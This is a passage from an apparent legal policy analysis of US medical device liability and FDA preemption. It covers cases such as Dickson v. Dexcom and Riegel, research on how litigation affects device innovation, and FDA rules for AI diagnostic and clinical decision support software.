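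Medtronic also had reasons to settle despite its success in court. Some claims were in state courts. Congress had also seemed ready to overturn *Riegel* at the end of 2009, according to *Medtech Product Liability in 2010* (2011), a review by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The firm writes that *Riegel* and stricter pleading rules had "extinguished" more than 8,000 Fidelis claims, which is hard to reconcile with a payment of $268 million.

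These cases are better evidence about compensation than about safety. All three products left the market, regardless of how well their makers were protected from lawsuits. Medtronic withdrew its lead four months before the Supreme Court decided *Riegel*, so it could not yet be sure that federal law would block the suits.

### Devices that change after approval

A device may change a great deal after premarket approval. To alter its design, label or production process, the maker usually files a supplement to the original application. FDA had approved the Sprint Fidelis as a supplement to an older lead's application, without requiring a trial in patients. FDA's records for 1995 to 2020 contain 888 original applications and 38,289 supplements, about 43 for every original (Galasso and Luo, 2024, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*).

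Patients with spinal cord stimulators are now challenging the protection supplements carry. These implants send electrical pulses through wires near the spinal cord to relieve chronic pain. Patients say the devices shocked or burned them, or that the wires moved. FDA approved Medtronic's first fully implantable stimulator in 1984, and the company has since changed it through more than 400 supplements. The complaints described in Star Tribune's *Medtech firms accused of changing spine devices* allege that these changes together produced a "materially different device" from the one FDA first approved.

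Four patients sued Medtronic and FDA in Minnesota. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people ask a court to set aside an arbitrary agency decision. They reasoned that if FDA should have required a new application, Medtronic could not use the old approval to block their product liability claims.

The judge dismissed the claims against FDA in *Keys v. Medtronic* on July 14, 2026. A plaintiff must already have an injury when the case begins, but the patients said theirs was Medtronic's use of preemption as a defense, which Medtronic raised only after they sued. The judge added that they would have lost anyway because they could identify no rule on when accumulated changes require a new application. The regulation they cited covers when a change requires a supplement. Yeary (2026), on a blog for defense lawyers, treats the ruling as an easy win for FDA. For patients,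 the ruling exposes a gap in the rules, because a maker can replace much of an approved device in small steps without ever reaching a stated point at which FDA must review the whole device again.

Nearly all the claims against Medtronic failed too. Kentucky and Tennessee, where the patients lived, allow one year to sue, and three of the four had waited too long. One had felt shock-like symptoms within two weeks of surgery in 2020 but did not sue until 2025. The fourth patient had received a second stimulator in 2024, and his claim that it was badly assembled survived. His claims about warnings failed because he could not point to any disclosure required by FDA that Medtronic had left out.

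A New Mexico case shows how specific such a complaint must be. In *Yusnukis v. Nevro* (February 2026), the patient alleged that the electrical resistance of his leads exceeded 18 ohms. The judge dismissed the manufacturing claim, along with six others, because the complaint identified no FDA specification that set such a limit. Reed Smith counts *Yusnukis* among 729 preemption rulings on approved devices and says the vast majority favor manufacturers. Rulings for patients, such as *DiToto* in Maryland, are rare.

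These devices' different regulatory histories also make it harder for patients to combine their cases. In June 2026 a federal panel grouped ten suits against Boston Scientific in California but refused to add suits against other makers. The panel reasoned that each manufacturer's stimulators have "their own regulatory histories," according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Scientific Spinal Cord Simulator Suits Sent to California* (2026).

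### Suppliers that stopped selling

The clearest evidence that liability harms innovation comes from companies that supplied materials to device makers. In the 1980s DuPont and Dow supplied plastics and silicone for many implants, though medical sales were a small part of their business. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and had the money to pay. Similar suits over silicone breast implants followed, and suppliers began to leave the implant market altogether.

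Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used the Vitek bankruptcy as a natural experiment. They compared patenting in implant technologies with patenting in other medical device technologies before and after 1990, using U.S. patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have discouraged inventors. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting in other device technologies. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left.

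The economists also found that American firms' implant patenting fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. This points to the shortage of materials, rather than a general loss of confidence in implants, as the cause. Patenting by the polymer suppliers themselves did not fall.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which shields suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, but the paper presents this as an illustration and does not claim to measure the law's effect. It estimates that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not subtract the injuries some of those devices would have caused, so it cannot show that society was worse off overall.

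### Makers that face lawsuits

In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 large device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020 and matched FDA applications to 37 multidistrict litigations against manufacturers, which together contained 215,483 cases. While litigation was active, a defendant became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the litigated type in a given year. The drop was about half as large for other firms selling that type.

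The typical litigation lasted about seven years, and applications recovered around the second year after it ended. The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of devices, and the firms kept patenting. Firms probably delay partly because a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. Courts differ on whether to allow this, and lawyers advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a suit. A rule meant to compensate patients may therefore delay their access to an improved version for years.

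Devices introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of death and injury, and such reports made up a smaller share of all their problem reports. Firms also filed more safety-related patents while the suits were active. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers did not know how many patients used each device, and a device can have fewer injury reports just because fewer doctors choose it.

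### Before and after *Riegel*

The same study offers some evidence on *Riegel*. After 2008, the chance of active litigation over approved devices fell by about three percentage points relative to high-risk devices sold through 510(k). Among approved devices, the link between litigation and fewer new products also disappeared. Galasso and Luo suggest that the surviving suits concerned manufacturing errors, which give a firm less reason to hold back a new design.

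They then used *Riegel* to estimate how litigation affects new applications. The estimate supports the direction of their main finding, but its size is not believable. It implies that litigation cuts the yearly probability of a new application by 141 percentage points, and a probability cannot fall by more than 100 points.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after *Riegel* relative to those in low-risk ones. Manufacturers may have introduced useful products that lawsuits had deterred, or products that patients would have been better off without. The paper also found changes in how physicians used devices, consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors, which would make doctors the more exposed defendants.

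None of this work isolates *Riegel*'s effect on how often approved devices injure patients. Lawsuits, new products and treatment choices are easier to count than injuries per patient treated, and the decision took effect nationwide at once, so there is no unaffected state to use as a comparison.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when FDA relaxed its rules for established device types. When FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, patents and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%, and serious injury reports did not rise significantly. When it moved device types from Class II to Class I, serious injury reports fell.

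Rogers attributes part of that fall to liability. In the early 1990s, courts often accepted FDA clearance as a defense for Class II devices, and manufacturers lost that defense when a device moved to Class I. The safety gains came mainly from larger firms. A small firm can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy, so lawsuits give it less reason to spend money on safety. Rogers detected no change in safety from a later round of reclassification, which came after clearance had stopped working as a defense. These findings are good evidence that liability can replace some review before sale, but only for familiar products such as ventilator tubing, whose dangers manufacturers already understood.

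### From implants to diagnostic software

Failures of diagnostic software are harder to notice than failures of these implants. A failing hip implant hurts, a surgeon removes it, and a registry can count the operation. The diabetic patient with the missed retinal disease gets no such warning. When her sight fades, she may reasonably blame diabetes, and she may not even know that a program read her photographs, so if she sues at all, she will sue late.

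Lawyers also need a pattern of failures before they invest in a large group of cases. From 1999 to 2019, FDA let manufacturers of certain devices submit some problem reports in summaries that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made litigation more likely, while the 5.8 million unpublished ones had no such effect. Missed diagnoses will often produce no report. Unless clinics routinely compare a program's results with what specialists later find, lawsuits will probably put less pressure on makers of diagnostic software than they did on makers of hip implants and surgical mesh.

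Once a patient suspects an error, software may be easier to investigate than an implant. An expert can run the patient's stored photographs through the program again to see whether it repeats the mistake, if the developer kept the version the clinic used. But if the software is updated often, patients harmed by different versions may have to prove different defects, and the developer may argue that their cases should not be combined.

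It is harder to predict whether litigation would slow the updates themselves. The 40% drop concerned applications for new products, and many software changes need no new application, including some that FDA authorizes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. But a developer that fixes a blind spot during a lawsuit would worry, as a hip maker would, that the fix will look like an admission. Delay could do more harm with software, because a single update can correct the error in every clinic at once.

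Suppliers to medical AI companies might also withdraw, as the plastics suppliers did. In their implant study, Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because harms are hard to predict and many innovators are start-ups that could go bankrupt and leave their suppliers to face the claims. For example, a small company might build a diagnostic product on a general-purpose model licensed from a much larger company that earns little from medicine. The larger company could refuse to license the model for diagnosis, or allow it only if a clinician reviews every result.

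## Does clearance protect the maker of an AI diagnostic?

Most AI products reach the market through 510(k), where *Lohr* generally lets a patient argue to a jury that the design was defective. The law firm FBT Gibbons concludes in *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims* that *Durnell* left that rule in place. Andrew Tauber, who writes for a defense lawyers' blog, thinks courts misread *Lohr* but concedes that the overwhelming majority of them reject preemption for devices without premarket approval. The maker of a cleared AI product can still win a lawsuit, but it usually needs other grounds, such as the patient's failure to prove a defect.

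Lawyers disagree about whether the 40 AI authorizations granted through De Novo classification protect makers from tort liability. FDA evaluates the safety and effectiveness of a De Novo device itself, as it does in premarket approval, and for a Class II device it also writes special controls. If those controls count as requirements specific to the device, § 360k(a) can block a patient's claims. The answer could affect many more than 40 products, because later devices of the same type must meet the same controls.

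### The silent glucose monitor

The leading case concerns the Dexcom G6, a skin patch that measures a diabetic patient's glucose continuously and sends the readings to a receiver or a phone. It replaces finger pricks and is supposed to sound an alarm when glucose reaches a dangerous level. As with autonomous AI, patients act on its readings without a clinician interpreting them first. FDA authorized it through De Novo in March 2018.

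Katelyn Dickson, who has Type 1 diabetes, switched to Dexcom's G6 glucose monitor in December 2021 on her doctor's advice. She was pregnant, and the user guide told pregnant patients not to use the device because its readings might be inaccurate. Dexcom paid her doctor more than $145,000 between 2019 and 2022. On October 27, 2022, Dickson's glucose dropped suddenly while she was driving, and she says the monitor failed to alert her. Her car struck a concrete driveway and culvert at 65 miles per hour. Emergency responders recorded a glucose level of 53 mg/dL, which is severely low.

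She sued Dexcom under Louisiana law over the monitor's design, its warnings and a broken express promise. Dexcom first tried to move the dispute to private arbitration, because she had ticked a box accepting its terms when she set up the phone app. Judge James Cain refused because the terms mentioned the company's website and software, and a reasonable user would not have known that installing an optional app meant giving up the right to sue over the device. A patient whose clinic runs a retinal program would usually not have accepted any terms.

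Dexcom did better on preemption. On July 15, 2024, in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana held that the special controls satisfied the first step of the *Riegel* test because they were device-specific requirements for the design and label. FDA had listed the risks of this type of monitor, including wrong treatment after a false reading, and matched each risk with controls. The controls covered how the monitor transmits data and how well it must perform in clinical studies. They also required the label to report accuracy at different glucose levels and the rates of correct, false and missed alerts. FDA had stated that a device must comply with these controls to stay out of Class III. According to Tauber, no court had previously found express preemption for a De novo device.

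Cain dealt with the second step in only a few sentences. Dickson was attacking a design and label that FDA had accepted, and had not accused Dexcom of breaking the special controls or of selling her a badly made unit. In Cain's view, she therefore wanted to add to the federal requirements. He relied partly on the Sprint Fidelis decision, which concerned a device with premarket approval. That reliance is the weakest part of the ruling, because FDA fixes the whole design in premarket approval, while these controls left Dexcom free to choose much of it. Requiring a company to disclose how often its alarm fails does not obviously excuse it from building a better one.

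### The failed argument from new evidence

Some manufacturers may strengthen a warning first and seek FDA's approval afterward if they have "newly acquired information" about a risk. Dickson argued that Dexcom should have done this, and Cain let her rewrite only her warning claim, to show what the company had learned. She had already alleged that reported injuries rose from 226 in 2018 to 1,548 in 2020 and 2,822 in 2023, but Cain thought those numbers showed only that reports increased after the product went on sale.

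Her new complaint relied on two articles by Jan Krouwer, who had analyzed problem reports about glucose monitors. One appeared in 2023, after the crash. The other used reports from 2019 and found that some G6 readings were grossly inaccurate, even in incidents classified as malfunctions rather than injuries. But Krouwer warned that the number of reports means little unless one knows how many people use the device, and he did not claim that Dexcom's monitors were worse than others.

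Cain dismissed the claim for good on September 25, 2024. In this second ruling, *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* (September 2024), he held that the rule on early label changes covers devices with premarket approval, not De Novo devices. He also found that even if the rule did apply, Dickson had not shown that the monitor posed a new kind of risk, or that its risks were more serious or frequent than FDA already knew. He refused to let her seek more evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. This put her in a difficult position, because the maker is the most likely to have the usage data that Krouwer lacked.

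Dickson also argued that Dexcom could have changed the label by filing a new 510(k). Cain answered that the G6 reached the market through De Novo because it had no equivalent, and that Dickson had not alleged any change to the device that would have required a filing. The first reason is unconvincing, because once FDA has put a De Novo device in Class II, its maker normally uses 510(k) for later changes that need review.

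In a second commentary, Tauber welcomes the outcome but thinks Cain should never have considered new evidence. He argues that a rule permitting a company to change its label does not require the change, so a state duty to make it would add to federal law. The Seventh Circuit reasoned this way about an approved device in *McMullen v. Medtronic* (2005). The argument is sound, provided there is already a federal requirement on the subject.

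### How specific must a control be?

Between the two *Dickson* rulings, a California federal judge reached the same conclusion in *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc.* (2024). Anthony Higginbottom, a minor, used a G6 with a Tandem insulin pump. He put on a new sensor on the evening of August 4, 2020, and it showed high glucose through the night. In the morning he gave himself extra insulin. According to his father's complaint, the reading was wrong and the pump then delivered more. He passed out at the wheel near Cheyenne, Wyoming, hit a county truck and died.

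His father sued both companies. Judge William Hayes held that § 360k(a) blocked the claims against Dexcom because FDA had written the special controls in response to Dexcom's request to classify the G6. The ruling offers less support for the second step of the test because the father's lawyers never answered Dexcom's argument on it, and Hayes treated the point as waived. He briefly explained his reasoning on warnings but did not analyze the design or manufacturing claims separately.

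Tandem lost its preemption argument on the same day. It said its pump had premarket approval, but the complaint alleged that FDA had later authorized a version through De Novo and then cleared a software update through 510(k). Hayes had to accept those allegations at that early stage, and Tandem had not argued that controls on a Class II pump could also block claims. He still dismissed the claims against Tandem for lack of detail, but he let the father try again against both companies.

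FDA did not publish the G6 controls in the Code of Federal Regulations until February 2022, 18 months after Higginbottom died, yet Hayes relied on the published text. In *Tuttle v. Dexcom* (2021), a Georgia judge had declined to find preemption for the same monitor because the controls were still unpublished. Dexcom could reasonably respond that FDA had imposed the controls when it authorized the monitor in 2018. But patients and their lawyers should be able to find the requirements that block a lawsuit, and they had to wait almost four years for these.

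Other rulings suggest that protection depends more on what an FDA control requires than on how the device reached the market. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), the Ninth Circuit blocked warning claims about tampons, a Class II device, because an FDA regulation specified what the label had to tell women about toxic shock syndrome. In *Kelsey v. Alcon Laboratories* (2019), a Utah trial court extended this protection to a product cleared through 510(k). According to the *Dickson* court, the *Kelsey* court treated FDA guidance on contact lens labels as a requirement. Tauber reports that the ruling blocked claims about design and manufacturing.

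Courts have refused preemption where the controls were vague or optional. An Ohio federal judge held in *Thompson v. DePuy* (2015) that FDA's labeling guidance for a cleared device was only a suggestion. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Bard over its blood-clot filters. The controls for those filters addressed infection and tissue reactions, which are risks of many devices that touch the body, and contained nothing specific to filters. A New York judge followed that reasoning for a De Novo device in *Desch v. Merz* (2023). *A de novo Look at the FDA's de novo Classification Process*, by defense lawyers Ringel and Kenneally (2023), concludes from *Desch* that a maker must prove its controls are specific enough and should expect FDA's review to be examined closely.

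### Would the Supreme Court agree with *Dickson*?

Law professors Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024) argue that the Supreme Court will probably allow suits over De Novo devices because it increasingly focuses on statutory text, though they call the result uncertain. They also think the Court should allow these suits, because they would make developers pay for the injuries they cause and provide a backup when FDA misses a danger in a new technology. Their paper, *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, was published five days after the first *Dickson* ruling.

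A backup is needed because FDA writes special controls when it knows least about a device. Sherkow and Aboy point out in *De Novo Devices, Patents, and Anticompetition* that regulators often cannot tell what will keep a new device safe until people have used it widely. Liquid bandages had been on sale for a decade when FDA found that they needed special controls because body heat could break down one of their ingredients. Simon and colleagues also believe that allowing lawsuits would preserve innovation, but that is harder to reconcile with Galasso and Luo's finding that device makers introduce fewer new products while litigation is active.

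Their prediction looks less secure since *Durnell*, where the majority relied closely on statutory text and ruled for the manufacturer. Section 360k(a) refers to "any requirement" that applies to the device, without mentioning premarket approval, and a special control is a requirement in the ordinary sense of the word. Patients' best response is to cite FDA's regulation, which limits preemption to specific federal requirements, and *Lohr*, which called for "a careful comparison" between the federal requirement and the state one. The regulation may carry less weight since *Loper Bright*.

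*Durnell* helps makers of Class II devices most on the question Cain struggled with. Kavanaugh's point that Monsanto's freedom to change its label would not have mattered is essentially Tauber's argument, now with the Supreme Court's authority. If a court accepts that special controls set the federal requirements for a label, a patient can no longer save her claim by showing that the maker could have changed the label on its own.

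But *Durnell* does not establish that special controls do this. Monsanto had to use the exact label that EPA had approved. The developer of a De Novo device submits a draft label, and the special controls usually list the subjects the label must cover. The developer can often add a warning later without FDA's permission. No federal rule fixes the label's complete text, so the main argument in *Durnell* does not apply.

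In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed farmers to sue over a pesticide label's statements about how well the product worked, because EPA did not review effectiveness when it registered the product. The Court preserved that limit in *Durnell* by distinguishing those claims from claims about safety, which EPA had reviewed. A patient could therefore argue that her claim concerns something FDA did not decide about her device. On balance, *Durnell* strengthens *Dickson* for warnings that a special control addresses directly. It adds little on whether a developer should have designed its program differently, because the pesticide clause covers only labels and packaging.

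### The special controls for retinal software

FDA's regulation for retinal diagnostic software, 21 C.F.R. § 886.1100, shows how much depends on how a court compares the two sets of duties. It covers prescription software that screens images of the eye for disease, and FDA wrote it when it authorized the first autonomous retinal product in 2018. The table uses the careful comparison from *Lohr* to compare the regulation's main controls with claims the diabetic patient might bring. No court has ruled on these examples.

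| What the special control requires | Claim it might block | Claim that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| A full technical description of the algorithm, minimum camera specifications, and safeguards against incorrect reports | The developer should have analyzed hazards by a different method | The algorithm was badly designed |
| Clinical tests of accuracy under expected conditions, including differences between users and cameras | The developer should have measured accuracy in some other way | The program's threshold missed too much disease |
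| A training program on taking good photographs, with tests of its effect on users | The developer should have given operators a different kind of course | The training materials contained errors |
| Warnings about image quality, about using the program for other diseases, and about the need for follow-up care | One of these warnings should have been stronger | The developer hid a weakness in certain patients |
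| A summary of test results on the label, with the margin of error and a description of the patients tested | The label should have presented the results differently | The published results were false |
| A protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The developer should have used a different definition | The developer ignored its own protocol |

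The second row matters most for the patient whose disease the program missed. The regulation makes the developer measure sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes the program catches, but sets no minimum. The glucose monitor's controls are stricter. For example, when the monitor reads below 70 mg/dl, the study must show that more than 85% of readings fall within 15 mg/dl of a blood measurement, after allowing for statistical error. Sherkow and Aboy cite another numerical limit, 200 milliamperes for the pulses of an external pacemaker. A jury that demanded a stricter number would be second-guessing FDA's choice, but FDA chose no number for the retinal program's sensitivity, so a jury that faulted it would be deciding a question the regulation leaves open.

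FDA reviewed the program's actual sensitivity before authorizing it and accepted the result, which is the developer's best argument for treating De Novo like premarket approval. However, the regulation does not make that result a binding requirement for the developer. *Riegel* depended on both FDA's safety review and the maker's duty to keep to the approved design.

A judge who followed *Dickson* closely would probably skip this comparison. Cain treated the controls as covering design and labeling in general. A judge who agreed would have little reason to let any claim in the last column proceed unless the patient alleged that the developer broke a control or departed from its own specifications. The judge would block her claims about the algorithm and the threshold, but claims about false results or an ignored protocol could survive as parallel claims. The narrower comparison fits *Lohr*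 better, but two trial courts have now ruled for Dexcom without making that comparison in detail for design claims.

### Do later products share the protection?

*IP and FDA Regulation of De Novo Medical Devices*, by Aboy and Sherkow, describes how later developers can use a De Novo product as their predicate. Those developers must meet the same special controls as the original product. If the controls blocked a claim against the maker of the first retinal program, they should probably also block the same claim against the maker of the second.

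*Lohr* does not rule this out, because the Court did not consider controls specific to pacemaker leads. Under *Dickson*, protection comes from the controls themselves, and the later product must also comply with them. The court in *Kelsey* applied this idea to a cleared product, though a single trial court decision carries little weight in other courts.

If the controls for stroke-alert software were specific enough, all 85 later clearances under that product code could give the makers some protection. Makers of products in older categories with generic controls would get none, as Bard found with its filters. Two developers could therefore take AI products of similar risk through the same 510(k) process and face very different exposure to lawsuits, depending on how precisely FDA wrote the controls for each category.

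Oddly, it would also give a later developer the same protection as the first, even though the later one may have given FDA less evidence. The first developer has to show that a new kind of device is safe and effective, while a later one has to show that its product is equivalent and meets the controls. A court could avoid this result by rejecting *Dickson* for both products, or by limiting protection to matters that a control settles precisely. The second option seems better because it protects a developer only where FDA has made a choice that a jury could contradict.

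### Fixing a flaw after clearance

If the developer of the retinal program learns that it misses disease in photographs from a popular new camera, negligence law may require the developer to warn clinics or correct the problem, as a reasonable company would. FDA's rules require a new 510(k) before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining the model to recognize disease in the new photographs would probably require one, because the change is meant to improve effectiveness. A bug fix that only restores the program to its cleared specifications usually would not.

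A 510(k) review typically takes months, and the developer must build and test the fix before applying. The developer could argue that state law cannot punish it for failing to release an update that federal law prohibited. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from generic drug makers in *PLIVA v. Mensing*. For software, the argument would cover only the delay caused by FDA review, so it would not excuse a developer that never applied. While the update is pending, the developer can usually suspend the program or tell clinics to stop using the new camera.

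Releasing the update without permission is also risky. In September 2025 patients filed a proposed class action against Dexcom after FDA sent it a warning letter about an unapproved change to the material in its G6 and G7 sensors, according to *Class Action Case Alleges Dexcom Continuous Glucose Monitors Are 'Adulterated,' Sold Illegally*. The special controls that helped Dexcom in *Dickson* may help less here, because these plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking federal rules. A software developer that rushed out a well-meant fix without permission could face a similar accusation if the fix harmed someone.

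Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, argues that patients should be better able to avoid preemption because AI tends to change and it is hard to see how it reaches its answers. FDA cannot predict every hazard of a program that may keep learning after review. This is a good reason for Congress to preserve lawsuits, but it is less useful in court. Under the current test, judges ask whether FDA set requirements and whether the patient's claim would add to them, and they do not usually consider how well FDA understood the technology. Tschider's point is stronger when a program has changed so much that the patient can argue FDA never authorized the version that harmed her.

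A predetermined change control plan, which Congress added to the device statute in December 2022, can remove much of the delay. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can release those changes without a new submission. A plan for the retinal program might allow retraining for additional cameras, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test photographs does not fall. It would not help with an unforeseen flaw or let the developer start screening for a different disease.

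The plan can also make the developer easier to sue, because it makes it harder to blame FDA's review for a late fix. The patient's lawyer can point out that the developer had permission to fix the problem and a tested method for doing so, yet left the old version running in clinics. If the developer releases an update without completing the promised tests, the patient can cite the plan as a specific federal commitment in a parallel claim.

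Whether the developer could use preemption against a claim that it updated too slowly again depends on how the product reached the market. A plan normally permits changes without requiring them. For a program with premarket approval, the reasoning in *McMullen* and *Durnell* suggests that § 360k(a) would block the claim, because a state duty to use that permission would be an additional requirement. For an ordinary cleared program, the claim should survive under *Lohr*, because FDA has set no requirement that the update would contradict. The developer of a De Novo program would have to persuade a court that one of the program's special controls already governs the flaw. The retinal regulation requires only a protocol for judging how significant a change is, and does not specify when the developer must make a change.

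## How do FDA rules treat a product with a human reviewer?

A developer can change what FDA requires by having a clinician review the software's output. For some software that works from a patient's records, this can remove the need for FDA authorization. Software that analyzes medical images still needs authorization, but the review changes what the developer has to prove.

Suppose the clinic in the retinal case also uses a second program that analyzes the patient's chart, including her blood sugar results, blood pressure and past eye reports, but no photographs. It suggests to the doctor that the patient see an eye specialist. The developer of the retinal program needs FDA's permission to sell it whether or not a doctor checks the result, but the developer of the chart program may not need permission.

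### The decision support exclusion

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The developer must intend the software to meet all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
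- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The rule on images and signals keeps most diagnostic AI under FDA's control. A program that produces findings from a scan is a device, although a program can summarize a radiologist's written findings without being one. Similarly, a single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while repeated readings from a continuous monitor count as a pattern. FDA concedes that the two lie on a continuum.

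The rule on recommendations does not cover software that advises patients or their caregivers, so that software remains a device. FDA's definition of a health care professional includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as physicians, so the reviewer need not be a specialist in the disease. The software must also leave the decision to the reviewer and not replace or direct the reviewer's judgment.

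Congress kept two safeguards. Software that meets the statutory test for Class III is still a device. The health secretary can also bring other software back under device law after finding, with public comment, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What counts as independent review

FDA recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by explaining the software in plain language. The explanation should cover the patients the software is for, the data it needs, the method behind it, and the results of the developer's validation studies. For each patient, the software should also point out missing or unexpected data. FDA expects this however complex the software is, and even if the method is proprietary.

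In one of FDA's examples, a program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time to consider the advice. FDA still treats the program as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which information it uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. FDA does not suggest that the program is inaccurate.

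The criterion works best for software that applies published rules. In another of FDA's examples, a program matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment guidelines and shows how her details fit each option, so a doctor can check the match against the guidelines. A program that learned its own rules from thousands of records is harder to review. A doctor can learn from a summary of its validation how often it is right for patients in general, but little about whether it is wrong for this one. Seeing the main variables helps somewhat, because a doctor might notice that the chart program relied on an old blood sugar result.

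The statutory test also depends on what the developer intends the software to enable. A developer can therefore satisfy it through design and labeling, without showing that clinicians review the recommendations or catch the wrong ones. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases." *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, by the law firm Katten, accordingly advises companies that want to avoid device regulation to invest in labeling and a transparent user interface.

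The developer of a chart program that avoids device regulation could not use section 360k(a) to block a patient's lawsuit, because that section covers only devices.

### What FDA loosened in 2026

FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the four criteria more strictly. In February 2023 the CDS Coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, and FDA refused in January 2025. On January 6, 2026, without a comment period, FDA abandoned some of the positions it had just defended, according to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026).

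One change concerns software that gives a single answer. FDA used to regard multiple options as necessary to preserve the clinician's independent judgment. It still considers single-answer software a device, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic and one that directs patients with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon. FDA could withdraw this policy without any action by Congress, because the policy limits enforcement and doesn't change the law.

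FDA also deleted a statement that software fails the recommendation criterion if it gives a risk score for a specific disease. A program can now estimate a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without facing FDA enforcement. FDA still regulates a program that predicts her risk over the next 24 hours.

FDA's 2022 guidance excluded urgent decisions under the recommendation criterion, and critics objected that the statute does not mention them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA kept the limit but moved it to the independent-review criterion. On January 29 the agency reissued the revised guidance to remove references to urgency that remained under the recommendation criterion. Moving the limit gives it a better basis in the statute,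 because a doctor without time to review a recommendation cannot review it independently. But the change exempts few urgent products from device regulation, and software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is still a device.

FDA justifies the limit by pointing to automation bias, which it defines as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestion. A clinician may follow the software's wrong advice, or may fail to act because it gave no prompt. FDA says the bias grows when people must act quickly, and cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper on decision aids for urgent tasks.

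The January changes could determine whether FDA reviews a program that calculates risk from a patient's chart, but they gave makers of imaging software nothing. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, which is accurate for the imaging software makers. FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse, which implies that some bias exists without it. Yet for non-urgent software, FDA generally accepts that a clinician with enough time, training and information will review the advice.

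### Triage, detection and diagnosis from images

For regulated products, the developer's stated purpose determines what evidence FDA wants. Three programs could run the same model on the same scan and still need different evidence. One might move a suspicious scan up the radiologist's list, another might mark the suspicious spot, and the third might estimate how likely the spot is to be cancer.

The table compares FDA's Class II regulations for these products with its regulation for autonomous retinal software.

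| Intended use | What the clinician does | Main evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (21 C.F.R. § 892.2080) | Reads every scan, with flagged scans first | The software's own accuracy, and proof that it prioritizes cases effectively, for example by shortening the wait |
| Detection aid (§ 892.2070) | Reads the scan with suspicious areas marked | Readers perform better with the software |
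| Diagnosis aid (§ 892.2060) | Finds a suspicious area, then considers the software's assessment of it | Readers perform better with the software |
| Autonomous retinal diagnosis (§ 886.1100) | Does not interpret the photographs first | The software's own accuracy in clinical tests, under expected conditions of use |

A fourth radiology regulation, § 892.2090, covers software that both detects and diagnoses, and it also requires evidence that readers improve with the software. If the developer of the retinal program added a specialist to read every photograph, it would therefore have to show that specialists do better with the program than without it, rather than that the program is accurate enough to use alone. That could be easier to show for a mediocre program, or harder for a good program whose users are already experts.

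Triage depends most on the assumption that, if the software misses a stroke, the scan will wait its normal turn and a radiologist will read it as carefully as any other. Kim's concern that physicians come to treat stroke alerts as diagnoses applies here, because a missing alert could also reassure them.

FDA recently had to say how much it trusts radiologists to catch software errors. On October 22, 2025, the imaging company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to let some makers of triage, detection and diagnosis software skip 510(k) review (date from Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The company argued that radiologists would readily detect changes that made the software unsafe, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption, including one from the Radiological Society of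 North America (RSNA).

FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that a mismatch between the software, the reader and the patient's true condition may not be discovered until after a misdiagnosis. A radiologist often cannot tell a correct cancer alert from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. FDA also refused to treat detection and diagnosis aids as interchangeable, because finding a lesion and scoring one the reader has already found require different tests.

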